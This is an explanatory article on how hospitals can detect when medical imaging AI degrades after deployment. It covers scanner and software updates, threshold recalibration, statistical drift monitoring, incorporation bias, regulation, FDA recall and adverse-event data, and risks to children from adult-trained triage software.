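The update also affects how far trial evidence applies. The Swedish MASAI trial used version 1.7, but version 2.1 has been available for clinical use since December 2024. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the newer version might find more cancers at screening than the trial did, but their results give less reason to expect a further fall in interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

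Some products report a measurement instead of a score. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance describes an update to software that counts and measures lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancers. After users noticed discrepancies, an internal audit compared the two versions' results on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. The guidance doesn't report how many scans the audit covered or which version was more accurate.

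Doctors often judge a nodule by whether it has grown, so a software update between two scans could mislead them even if both versions were reasonably accurate. Suppose the old version measured a nodule at 100 cubic millimetres last year, and the new version would have measured the same nodule at 130. If the nodule hasn't changed, it will appear to have grown by 30% on this year's scan. A hospital could avoid this by running the new version on the old scan as well.

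### How much the images vary

The upgrade in Aberdeen was one of many changes to mammography machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used technical data collected from 498 British machines between January 2023 and February 2024. The data came from the headers of test images that staff take during routine quality checks.

The 498 machines covered seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. That makes 36 combinations of model and version before counting any other settings. The audit also found ten different image processing settings on 43 machines of one Siemens model. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and each unit processed its images differently. One centre had a Siemens setting that was named after the centre and matched no other machine in the audit.

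Much of this variety exists to suit human readers, since centres can often choose the contrast and sharpening they prefer. They can also choose the X-ray dose. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose, and only about a third used the standard. A higher dose makes an image less grainy, but the longer exposure gives the woman more time to move and blur it.

Mackenzie and colleagues also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024. Between two and six software versions were in use at once. One version was used for ten years, others for only a year or two. Developers can't easily keep up with these changes, because they need years of follow-up to confirm that a woman in the training data was healthy. By then, hospitals may have replaced the software that produced her image. Hospitals also can't always reverse an upgrade that worsens the AI's results.

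The audit did not run any AI, so it can't show how many of these differences matter. An upgrade can even improve results. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, researchers trained several models to diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound data, then tested them on data from before and after a software update. Two of the models did better on the new data and one did worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that an upgrade is safe for its own AI just because another product still worked well after it.

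Even identifying which upgrade caused a problem can be hard. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute the jump in Aberdeen to Hologic's version 1.10.0.412, but the Aberdeen team reported that it was version 1.8. Version 1.10.0.412 raised the dose for thinner breasts and offered a new way of displaying the breast's edge, either of which might have affected Mia's scores. If the Aberdeen team is right, neither change can explain the jump.

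### Images that never arrive

Some changes prevent the AI from running at all. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly runs of one of them, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, fell to zero. The clinic's computers selected scans for it by their text descriptions, and somebody had changed the description. Staff ran the algorithm on request until they had updated the selection rules. A second algorithm, which outlines the prostate, stopped receiving scans after a change to the clinic's computer systems.

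*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when Aberdeen began using Mia on current patients in 2023. An error in an old computer system ended mammographers' sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never went to Mia. Two people still read each of those mammograms, so the women received the usual care.

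Missing results are harder to notice with triage software that sends an alert only when it finds something. A brain scan that never reached the software would keep its ordinary place on the worklist, just like a scan the software had analyzed and not flagged.

### Resetting the threshold

If an upgrade raises every score by the same amount, resetting the threshold solves the problem completely. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.03 would restore both the 85% sensitivity and the 10% false alarm rate. But a new threshold can't undo a change in ranking, and it doesn't help with a tool that measures nodules.

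The best way to choose a threshold is to use images from women whose outcomes are known, but collecting images of enough cancers can take years, as it did for the Swiss programme's Philips machines. A service that wanted a separate threshold for each version of a machine's software, as Kheiron calculated for Aberdeen, would need enough cancers for every version. The Aberdeen team expected that many centres would lack the data or expertise to choose thresholds themselves.

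A quicker method, like flagging the same share of women on every brand of machine, uses only the scores. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that recalibrates an AI without data on who has the disease. The software adjusts the new scores until their distribution matches the old one. If 10% of women scored above 1.28 before an upgrade and 10% score above 2.03 after it, the software treats 2.03 as equivalent to 1.28.

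This works if only the images have changed and the patients have stayed the same. Otherwise, the correction could remove a real difference. Suppose a hospital uses the product from the invented example on a group of patients. The disease affects 10% of the group, and the product flags 17.5% of the group. If the share with the disease then doubles to 20%, the product should flag more people. To keep the flagged share at 17.5%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold, and sensitivity would fall from 85% to 71%. The danger is smaller in breast screening, where cancer is rare and most flags are false alarms.

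A hospital can also postpone changes to its machines. During the roughly seven-month study in Aberdeen in 2023, the screening service paused all hardware and software changes to its X-ray units because of what had happened in the earlier test. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but lack of time and the rules on data and approvals prevented this. De Vries and colleagues instead used thresholds derived from the old images, although both Mia and the X-ray units were by then running newer software. Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, up from 13.0% in the earlier test. The team could not tell whether the increase was due to the X-ray units' new software or natural variation.

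## How soon could a hospital notice that a model is failing?

In live use, staff would easily notice a jump in flags like the one after the X-ray upgrade in Aberdeen, but a hospital has to check deliberately for a rise in missed cancers.

Crashes are also easy to notice, though not always easy to explain. Cook and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain. It crashed more and more often during 2024. The specialists who use the outlines noticed each time, because they had to draw the arteries by hand, which took 44 minutes instead of 19. But every crash looked different, and the team found the cause only at the annual review. New CT scanners were producing larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. An algorithm that finishes normally but gives a wrong answer is harder to catch, and the clinic mostly depends on somebody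 reporting it.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes "soft" failures, in which accuracy declines gradually, from "hard" ones, in which an unusual image causes a sudden error. A hard failure can still be silent, because the hospital gets no warning if the model gives an unreadable image a confidently low score.

### Nine weeks at best

Suppose a service screens 200 women for cancer each working day. The AI normally flags 10% of them, or about 20 a day, and chance seldom moves that number by more than 8 or 9. If an upgrade raises the share to 30%, the AI will flag about 60 women a day, and staff will notice the change by the end of the first day.

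Now suppose the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The service needs enough cancers to distinguish a real fall from bad luck. A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects the real fall 80% of the time. The number of cancers it needs is

[(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At 8 cancers a week, this takes about nine weeks. The AI would miss about 14 of the 69 cancers instead of the usual 7.

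| Change | What the service counts | Time to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags rise from 10% to 30% of women | Flags | 1 day |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | Missed cancers, if known at once | 9 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | Missed cancers, if known at once | 32 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, with no change in false alarms | Flags | About 17 years |

The time in the last row is so long because the service loses less than one flag a week, while its weekly total often varies by 10 or more. Counting flags works much better if an upgrade lowers every score. In the earlier invented example, where sensitivity fell from 85% to 61%, this service's weekly flags would drop from about 106 to 26.

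If a hospital checks one product every nine weeks, a 5% false alarm rate means about one false alarm every three years, which is bearable. A hospital that checks a dozen products would have several a year. It could cut the rate to 0.1%, but each check would then need 160 cancers, which would take 20 weeks to accumulate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends getting a statistician's help with this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

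These calculations, like some simulations of monitoring, assume that the service learns at once which women have cancer. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), for example, tracked a mammography model's sensitivity in batches of 1,000 with the diagnoses already known. In practice, the delay depends on how the service uses the AI. If a radiologist also reads every mammogram, she will find many of the cancers that the AI misses, and biopsies will confirm them within weeks. If the AI removes low-scoring women from the worklist, nobody looks at their images, and a missed cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or at a later screening.

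*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports on 18 interval cancers in American women who had previously had breast surgery or a biopsy. Doctors diagnosed these cancers a median of 239 days after a normal screening result. In Britain, where women are screened every three years, the delay can be much longer. Kelly and colleagues evaluated Google's AI in London using the cancers known after three months, which gave them an early result but left out cancers found later.

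Interval cancers are also rare, and most of them are little help in judging whether the AI has got worse. According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (2023), programmes report between 0.7 and 4.9 per 1,000 women screened, and only an estimated 22% of these cancers would have been detectable on an earlier mammogram.

### Watching the images and the scores

A hospital can look for changes without knowing who is ill. It can compare recent images with older ones on which the AI worked well, or compare the AI's scores for the two sets.

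A separate neural network first reduces each image to a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A common test, maximum mean discrepancy, then measures how similar the images are within each batch and between the two batches. If images resemble those in their own batch more than those in the other, something may have changed. The computer then repeatedly shuffles the images between the batches and measures again to see whether chance could explain the difference.

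Scores are simpler to compare. A hospital can track them with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which keeps a running total. Suppose the AI normally flags 10% of examinations, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag have doubled. Each flag adds 0.60 to the total and each unflagged examination subtracts 0.095, but the total can't go below zero. In a normal run of 100 examinations, ten flags add 6.0 and the other 90 subtract 8.6, so the total stays low. If the odds double, about 18 flags add 10.8 and the rest subtract 7.8, so the total climbs by about 3 per hundred examinations until it crosses a limit and sets off an alarm.

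*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 stored chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, using a research model that looked for 14 findings. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, radiologists could easily see that the X-rays had changed, but the model's average AUC hardly moved. A test that combined the images with the model's scores detected the change after a delay. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure whether the model overlooked it.

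Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by replacing part of a batch with X-rays from one kind of patient. With 4,000 images per batch, the combined test detected the change when they replaced 40% of a batch with X-rays of men. With 500 images, it didn't detect even a 50% replacement. Replacing 5% of a batch with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. They could not explain this difference, but it means that a hospital might notice a change affecting young patients long before one affecting old patients.

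The screening service in the example would collect 4,000 examinations in four weeks. A hospital that does five heart MRI scans a day would need about three years.

Tests on images and tests on scores detect different changes. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried both with research models on stored images. When they changed the mix of scanners in a batch of 250 mammography examinations, a test on the scores detected the change 25% of the time, while most tests on the images detected it at least 80% of the time. Tests on the scores were better at detecting a change in how common a condition was. The mammography model assessed breast density, so the exact figures may not apply to cancer detection.

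A disadvantage of the tests on images is that they can lead a hospital to investigate a harmless change, such as a new scanner that alters the images without making the AI less accurate. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested three methods on eye photographs and found that comparing scores worked better than the similarity test on images. The similarity test's performance also depends on the choice of network, and Roschewitz and colleagues got better results from it by using networks that had learned to describe images without any disease labels.

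An alarm does not show what has changed, which a hospital needs to know before it resets a threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues' method estimates the disease's current prevalence from the scores, draws a new comparison batch with that prevalence from the old images, and repeats the test. If the difference disappears, the change in prevalence explains it. If it remains, the images themselves have changed.

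Hospitals can also monitor each site or machine separately, so that averaging does not hide a problem at one of them. In a simulation with breast imaging data, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found that monitoring each site separately performed 1.4–10.3% better than pooled monitoring on a measure that combines missed changes and false alarms.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) proposes checking individual cases instead of batches. Several other models analyze the same brain scan, and their level of agreement with the main product indicates which results to review more closely. This could catch an isolated error that batch tests would miss, but not an error that all the models share.

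In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform with two commercial chest X-ray products, using stored images from two NHS trusts. Some of the team work for the company that makes the platform. At one trust, the platform marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of the 78 had real problems such as poor positioning. The team had set the limit so that slightly under a tenth of the images would exceed it, so the count itself means little. CUSUM charts of the products' results raised four alarms, although neither product had changed. The team ran many charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so some of the four may have occurred by chance.

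The other trust has no such results because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted it. A breast screening service that kept its scores for only 30 days could not look up the AI's score for a woman who returned with cancer eight months later.

### When radiologists have seen the answer

Hospitals can also notice failures when radiologists disagree with the software. In interviews with 16 radiologists, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that the most common way of monitoring AI was to compare its results with the radiology reports. This is quick and inexpensive, and it reveals errors that a radiologist can see. But it misses any error that the radiologist and the software both make, and it becomes misleading if radiologists start to follow the software's errors.

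The invented figures below show how this could happen with software that detects collapsed lungs. The radiologists report every collapsed lung that the AI flags. At first, they also find nearly all the ones it misses. A year later, the AI is less accurate, but the radiologists have come to trust it and look less carefully at X-rays it hasn't flagged.

| For every 100 patients with a collapsed lung | At first | A year later |
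|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 90 | 80 |
| Found by radiologists without a flag | 9 of 10 | 5 of 20 |
| Recorded in the reports | 99 | 85 |
| AI's sensitivity, judged by the reports | 91% | 94% |
| AI's true sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Missed by both | 1 | 15 |

The AI appears to have improved when it is judged by the reports. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) describes the general problem, incorporation bias, in which a test looks more accurate than it is because its result helped determine the reference standard.

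Something like this may have happened in live use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an American hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. A hospital that treated its radiologists' reports as the truth would conclude that the share of correct flags had risen from 70% to 88%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had become too deferential.

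Luis and colleagues had the same difficulty. At each of two trusts, four readers accepted or rejected the AI's results on stored X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI rose at one trust from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the team's statistical model, but did not rise at the other. The team had no independent record of which results were correct, so the increase could reflect either justified confidence in the AI or automation bias.

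Using patients' outcomes instead of reports doesn't fully solve the problem, because the AI can affect outcomes too. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of software that warns of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors respond to a correct warning with antibiotics and prevent the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm. In breast screening, a woman is more likely to have a biopsy if the AI has flagged her.

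### The Royal College's audit for collapsed lung

The Royal College of Radiologists includes a sample audit for software that detects collapsed lungs in its monitoring guidance. The audit begins in shadow mode. A computer searches the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares the results with the AI's findings. When the two differ, someone reviews the case, ideally an expert radiologist.

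The hospital can then calculate the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. It also calculates an "enhanced detection rate", the share of all confirmed cases that the AI flagged but the original report missed. If there are 50 confirmed collapsed lungs and the AI flagged 4 that the original reports missed, the rate is 8%.

Once clinicians can see the AI's results, the hospital repeats the audit. It also checks how often emergency doctors recorded a collapsed lung before the radiologist's report arrived. If this happens more often than it did before, the AI may be speeding up recognition. A hospital that can't search its reports by computer can do a simpler audit, in which staff review only the X-rays that the AI flagged. This shows how many flags are right but won't reveal collapsed lungs that the AI missed.

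In the College's example, disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, which prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The figures are hypothetical, and the College leaves each department to set its own limits. By the standard used for the screening example, distinguishing 3% from 8% would take about 260 cases in each audit. A hospital that sees one collapsed lung a day would need more than eight months to collect enough cases for one audit.

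The audit's main weakness is that it counts a result as correct whenever the AI and the report agree. In shadow mode, this hides only cases that both got wrong independently, but in live use it also hides errors the radiologist made by following the AI. According to the guidance, a hospital looking only for changes over time may not need experts to establish the truth in every case, provided it uses the same method throughout. But how the radiologists read scans may change during that time. In the invented example, disagreements over patients with a collapsed lung fall from 9 to 5 while the number of patients missed by both rises from 1 to 15.

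Researchers take the same shortcut, as in the Swedish study of stroke software. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) evaluated lung-clot software in a hospital that was using it, without rereading the scans on which the software and the report agreed. This affects how accurate the software and the reports appear, but not which did better.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend also checking a random sample of cases where the AI and clinicians agree, using reviewers who don't know the AI's verdict. Their paper is about AI that grades medical text, but the reasoning applies to images. In one invented example, the AI and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes even though the AI missed all five unsafe notes.

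### What independent answers cost

Shadow mode keeps the radiologists' reports independent, and in London it revealed the excess flags within about two weeks. But patients get no benefit from the AI while its results are hidden, and a successful test doesn't guarantee that the AI will stay accurate in use. A hospital could test each new version the same way, running that version in the background while clinicians keep using the old one, if the developer supports both.

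Once the AI is in live use, radiologists can reread a random sample of images without seeing its results. This takes many readings when disease is rare. If the screening service rereads 100 unflagged mammograms a week, it will find about one missed cancer every 11 weeks when the AI's sensitivity is 90%, and one every 6 weeks when it is 80%. Telling these two rates apart would take about 90 weeks and 9,000 extra readings, even if the rereading caught every cancer. The service could find missed cancers faster by rereading images that scored just below the threshold, but it would have to analyse them separately from the random sample, because they don't represent all unflagged images.

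Rereading matters more if no radiologist normally looks at the images. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that hospitals can't audit disagreements between the AI and radiologists when the AI reports normal X-rays by itself, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of those X-rays.

With much less effort, a hospital can keep a set of old images with known diagnoses and run them through every new version of the AI. With 200 confirmed cancers, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean 20 more misses, which the hospital could discover before any patient was affected. This check would have revealed the changes in score between versions of the tuberculosis software, but not the problem in Aberdeen, because the old images would have come from before the X-ray upgrade. The hospital also has to keep the images away from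 the developer. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a test set stops being independent once its results start to guide changes to the software.

A hospital could also run the AI in the background for a random share of patients and hide its results from clinicians. The reports on those patients would stay independent of the AI for as long as the hospital kept doing this, and comparing those patients with the others would show whether the AI was helping. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes between data from ordinary use and data from deliberate interventions like this one, which require fewer assumptions about why clinicians treated some patients differently.

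If the AI works, however, the patients without it lose the benefit. In a service that uses AI in place of a second reader, their scans would also need another human reading. Leaving the AI off for 10% of women would give the screening service fewer than one cancer a week for the comparison, so collecting 69 cancers would take about 86 weeks. The service could get an answer sooner by leaving the AI off for more women, but then more of them would go without a tool that may be working.

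## Who has to look for failures, and what do the records show?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, manufacturers have most of the legal duty to monitor their products after sale. But hospitals hold the best evidence of missed disease: radiologists' reports, biopsy results and later scans. Hugh Harvey, who runs the British firm Hardian Health, told a 2026 radiology congress that manufacturers depend on hospitals for this information, according to DI Europe's *AI after deployment*. He said manufacturers that don't collect it risk losing the CE mark they need to sell their products in the EU.

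### Duties after sale

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor safety, performance and adverse events for as long as a product is in use. It applies to AI but has no provisions specifically for software that learns from data, according to *Post market surveillance for AI in medical imaging*. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices. An amendment delaying these duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Another law firm, CMS, gives the new starting date for high-risk AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028.

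In Britain, regulations passed in 2024 strengthened manufacturers' duties. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' March 2026 guidance, manufacturers must monitor performance and analyse feedback throughout a product's life, in proportion to the risk. Separately, radiation safety rules have required hospitals since 1 October 2024 to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. For each product, the inventory lists the company, brand name, current version, year of first installation and year the hospital installed the current version. The rules don't require hospitals to list software for MRI and ultrasound, but the College suggests including it.

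If a manufacturer announces a fault in one version, a hospital can check the inventory to see whether it has that version. The inventory would have been little help with the X-ray upgrade in Aberdeen, because it doesn't cover the X-ray units' own software and records only the year of a change.

The College also wants each department to put a named person in charge of monitoring and to report incidents directly to the national regulator, whether or not the manufacturer is involved. It defines an incident as an event that injured someone, nearly did so, or affected the diagnosis or treatment they could receive, so a cancer missed because of AI would qualify. But this is professional guidance, and the College acknowledges that hospitals need money, expertise and computer systems to follow it.

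In the United States, reporting duties mostly begin with a particular event. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties. A gradual loss of accuracy may go unreported because there may be no single event to report. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also file quarterly updates on changes in their training data and in the conditions in which hospitals use the product.

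The FDA has paid more attention to changes that manufacturers make on purpose. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes planned changes, such as retraining the model on new images, and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An industry blog post, *PCCP Drift Monitoring Protocol for AI Imaging Devices* (Chen, 2026), reports that the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in August 2025 and that 30 of the 295 AI devices authorised that year had one. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, changes outside the plan may need new validation.

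These plans could prevent some of the problems with new versions of tuberculosis software if manufacturers tested each version at the thresholds that clinics use. They would help less when a hospital upgrades its scanners, because the AI itself hasn't changed. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* argues that the current rules leave open the more basic question of who has to respond when a clinician or patient finds that an authorised product no longer suits the way a hospital works.

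### Few recalls, mostly for ordinary faults

A recall in the United States can mean that a manufacturer withdraws a device or corrects it where it is. Three studies have counted recalls of AI devices. They used overlapping FDA lists, so their totals can't be added together, and all three include devices outside radiology.

| | Lee and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
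| AI devices examined | 950 | 691 | 903 |
| Devices recalled at least once | 60 (6.3%) | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalls counted | 182 | 113 | – |
| Time since authorisation | 43% of recalls within a year | – | Median of 15 months |

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, attribute 109 of the 182 recalls they studied to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. The first category includes laboratory machines and other devices that make no images, so it is not a count of missed disease. The causes that Lin and colleagues list are often mundane, such as a weak battery, a faulty lock that prevented scanning and noise loud enough to damage hearing. They attribute 85 of the 113 recalls they studied to software, but that includes software that lost scans or sent them to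 several patients.

Many devices on the FDA's list are scanners or other machines with some AI inside, and these have more parts that can break than standalone software does. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. In radiology, manufacturers had recalled 30 of 692 devices, or 4.3%.

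Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA's main route to market may overlook early failures, because 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that take that route. That comparison is a little unfair to AI, because many of the AI devices were too new to have had late recalls. A better measure is the estimated share of devices with a first recall, which accounts for how long each device has been on the market. It was 3.4% in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The yearly risk therefore does fall, from 3.4% to below 1%, either because most faults appear early or because people look hardest for them when a product is new.

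Both Lee's and Ren's teams found more recalls among devices without published clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues estimate that a lack of validation multiplies the odds of a recall by 2.8. But Ren and colleagues' results became much less certain once they adjusted for other differences, such as whether a device included hardware. Devices whose documents didn't make clear whether a study had been done had 1.39 times the risk (plausible range 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no difference.

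In two studies, more than half of the recalled devices had no public report of a problem. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event database and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of 43 recalled devices. Lin and colleagues found no adverse event for 26 of their 40. Manufacturers presumably discovered many of these faults themselves or heard about them in other ways. A hospital that searched the public databases before buying one of these devices would have found no warning.

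### Two reports about triage software

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, for reports from 2010 to 2023 about 823 AI devices and found 943. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, neither of which makes images, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which the four largest product categories make up 82%.

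The FDA's category for radiology triage software, which includes products that flag strokes and brain haemorrhages, had two reports. Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans had 101.

One of those 101 reports shows how a missed diagnosis can be discovered. In January 2019, a patient's heart analysis came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain and another CT scan, and doctors realised that the first result had been wrong. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, investigated and blamed one of its analysts, not the software. Babic and colleagues therefore argue that "injury" was the wrong category for the report, since the device had not caused the harm. I think separating the software from the analyst is wrong from the patient's point of view, because the patient received one result from a service that combined both. But anyone who wants to know how often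 the AI itself fails needs to separate them.

The database also exaggerates some harms. It lists two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but each report either states that the death was unrelated to the device or gives no sign that the device was involved.

All 943 reports omit where the event happened, and 32% omit the date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without a date, an investigator can't check whether a failure followed a software update. In 73% of the reports, it is unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional.

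According to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), an earlier analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning found that 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. These are shares of the reports, so they don't show how often AI harms patients. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many patients the devices had been used on and how many harmful events had gone unreported.

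### Why a missed cancer seldom becomes an AI incident

Suppose the AI gives a woman's mammogram a low score, a radiologist also sees nothing wrong, and 14 months later the woman finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. Her doctors have no particular reason to think about the software. To establish that the AI missed the cancer, somebody would have to go back to the old images and decide that it had been visible. Often it wasn't, in which case neither the radiologist nor the AI made an obvious mistake.

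If the cancer was visible, the hospital will probably treat it as the radiologist's error, because she signed the report. She may not remember whether the AI's result influenced her. To find out what the AI contributed, the hospital would need the original score, which it may not have kept.

Even with the score, it is unclear whether one miss counts as a malfunction. A good product misses some cancers, and if its sensitivity falls, each extra miss looks like the expected ones. Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If software gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it may still be accurate, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong. The problem is visible only across a group of patients, but the reporting system collects individual cases.

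A hospital that files a report has to identify the software by more than its product name. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis finding that 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had gone through version updates, and they note that records of versions and of safety events are poorly linked. They propose a report that includes the version, the software's output, what the clinician did in response and what happened to the patient. Reporting systems designed for hip implants and stents had little need for most of this information.

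Doctors may also just stop using a bad product. Babic and colleagues describe hypothetical triage software that physicians find useless and ignore. Nobody is hurt, so nobody has to tell the regulator, and the next hospital buys the same product. The American hospital that abandoned its stroke software because most flags were false published its experience, but the law doesn't generally require this.

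So the two reports about triage software are poor evidence that such software rarely fails, and they are no evidence of hidden injuries. The best evidence of inaccuracy comes from researchers who test products against known diagnoses. Sarah Katharina Herber of the University Medical Center Mainz presented a test of three commercial lung nodule products on the stored scans of 152 patients whose diagnoses had been confirmed from tissue. DI Europe reports that the products generally detected the nodules well but differed considerably in how they classified them. In some subgroups, the false negative rate was between 70% and 100%, though the subgroups were small, so the exact rates are unreliable. A radiologist who saw one of these errors at work would probably not have reported it.

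### Children on an adult worklist

Software can harm children without malfunctioning. According to the Royal College's guidance, the American College of Radiology (ACR) warned the public in 2022 about an AI product that had failed to detect bleeding in a child's brain. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes the ACR's concern somewhat differently, as triage software for adults moving important findings in children down the queue. The warning is serious, but the case is thinly documented, since neither account names the product or reports what happened to the child.

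When the ACR issued its warning, its catalogue of FDA-cleared products included no triage, detection or diagnosis software cleared for children. ACR's *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* reports that only six of the 193 products in the catalogue in July 2022 were cleared for children, and all six processed images or took measurements. But children often have their scans in hospitals that mainly treat adults. Just over a quarter of children's CT scans took place at children's hospitals, according to ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022).

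Hospitals can't always tell whether a product is suitable for children. The Royal College cites a 2025 review, *Safe for kids?*, which found that appropriate use in children was unclear for 41% of radiology AI devices. The College advises getting written confirmation from the manufacturer. Even a label that includes children is weak evidence of suitability. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* reports that of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children in 2024, only 28 were known to have been tested on data that included children. Another 22 had been tested only on adults, and there was no information about the other 99.

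Software trained on adults can do very badly on children. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* mentions a system that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays and had a sensitivity as low as 19% in children. It also reports that adult-trained models tend to be less accurate in children, particularly those under two.

A hospital can avoid these errors by running the software only on adults, but children may then wait longer. Suppose each scan takes ten minutes to read and a child's scan is tenth in line. If the software flags three adult scans from further down the list and moves them to the top, the child waits half an hour longer than without the software. That delay could be dangerous if the child has a brain haemorrhage, even though the software worked as its manufacturer promised.

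The Royal College's guidance gives a hypothetical example of this. A radiographer notices something abnormal on a child's head scan but doesn't alert anyone because she assumes the AI will move the scan up the list. The AI isn't authorised for children and doesn't prioritise the scan, so the radiologist finds the haemorrhage several hours later. The hospital keeps the software for adults and changes its worklist so that every child's head scan goes to the top. That seems a sensible remedy where children's scans are few, and it doesn't require better AI.

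ACR's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* recommends that hospitals check for the problem by comparing how long children wait before and after the software arrives. Hospitals would still need this check if the software were extended to older children, because the youngest would still be left out. Researchers have tested an adult-trained haemorrhage detector on patients aged 6 to 17, and in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) Dr Sammer, chair of the ACR's working group on AI for children, asked how such an extension would affect the patients it still excludes.

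### Counting together

Hospitals that use the same product could notice a loss of accuracy much sooner by pooling their cases. Twenty hospitals could collect enough cases of collapsed lung for an audit in two weeks, while one hospital would need more than eight months.

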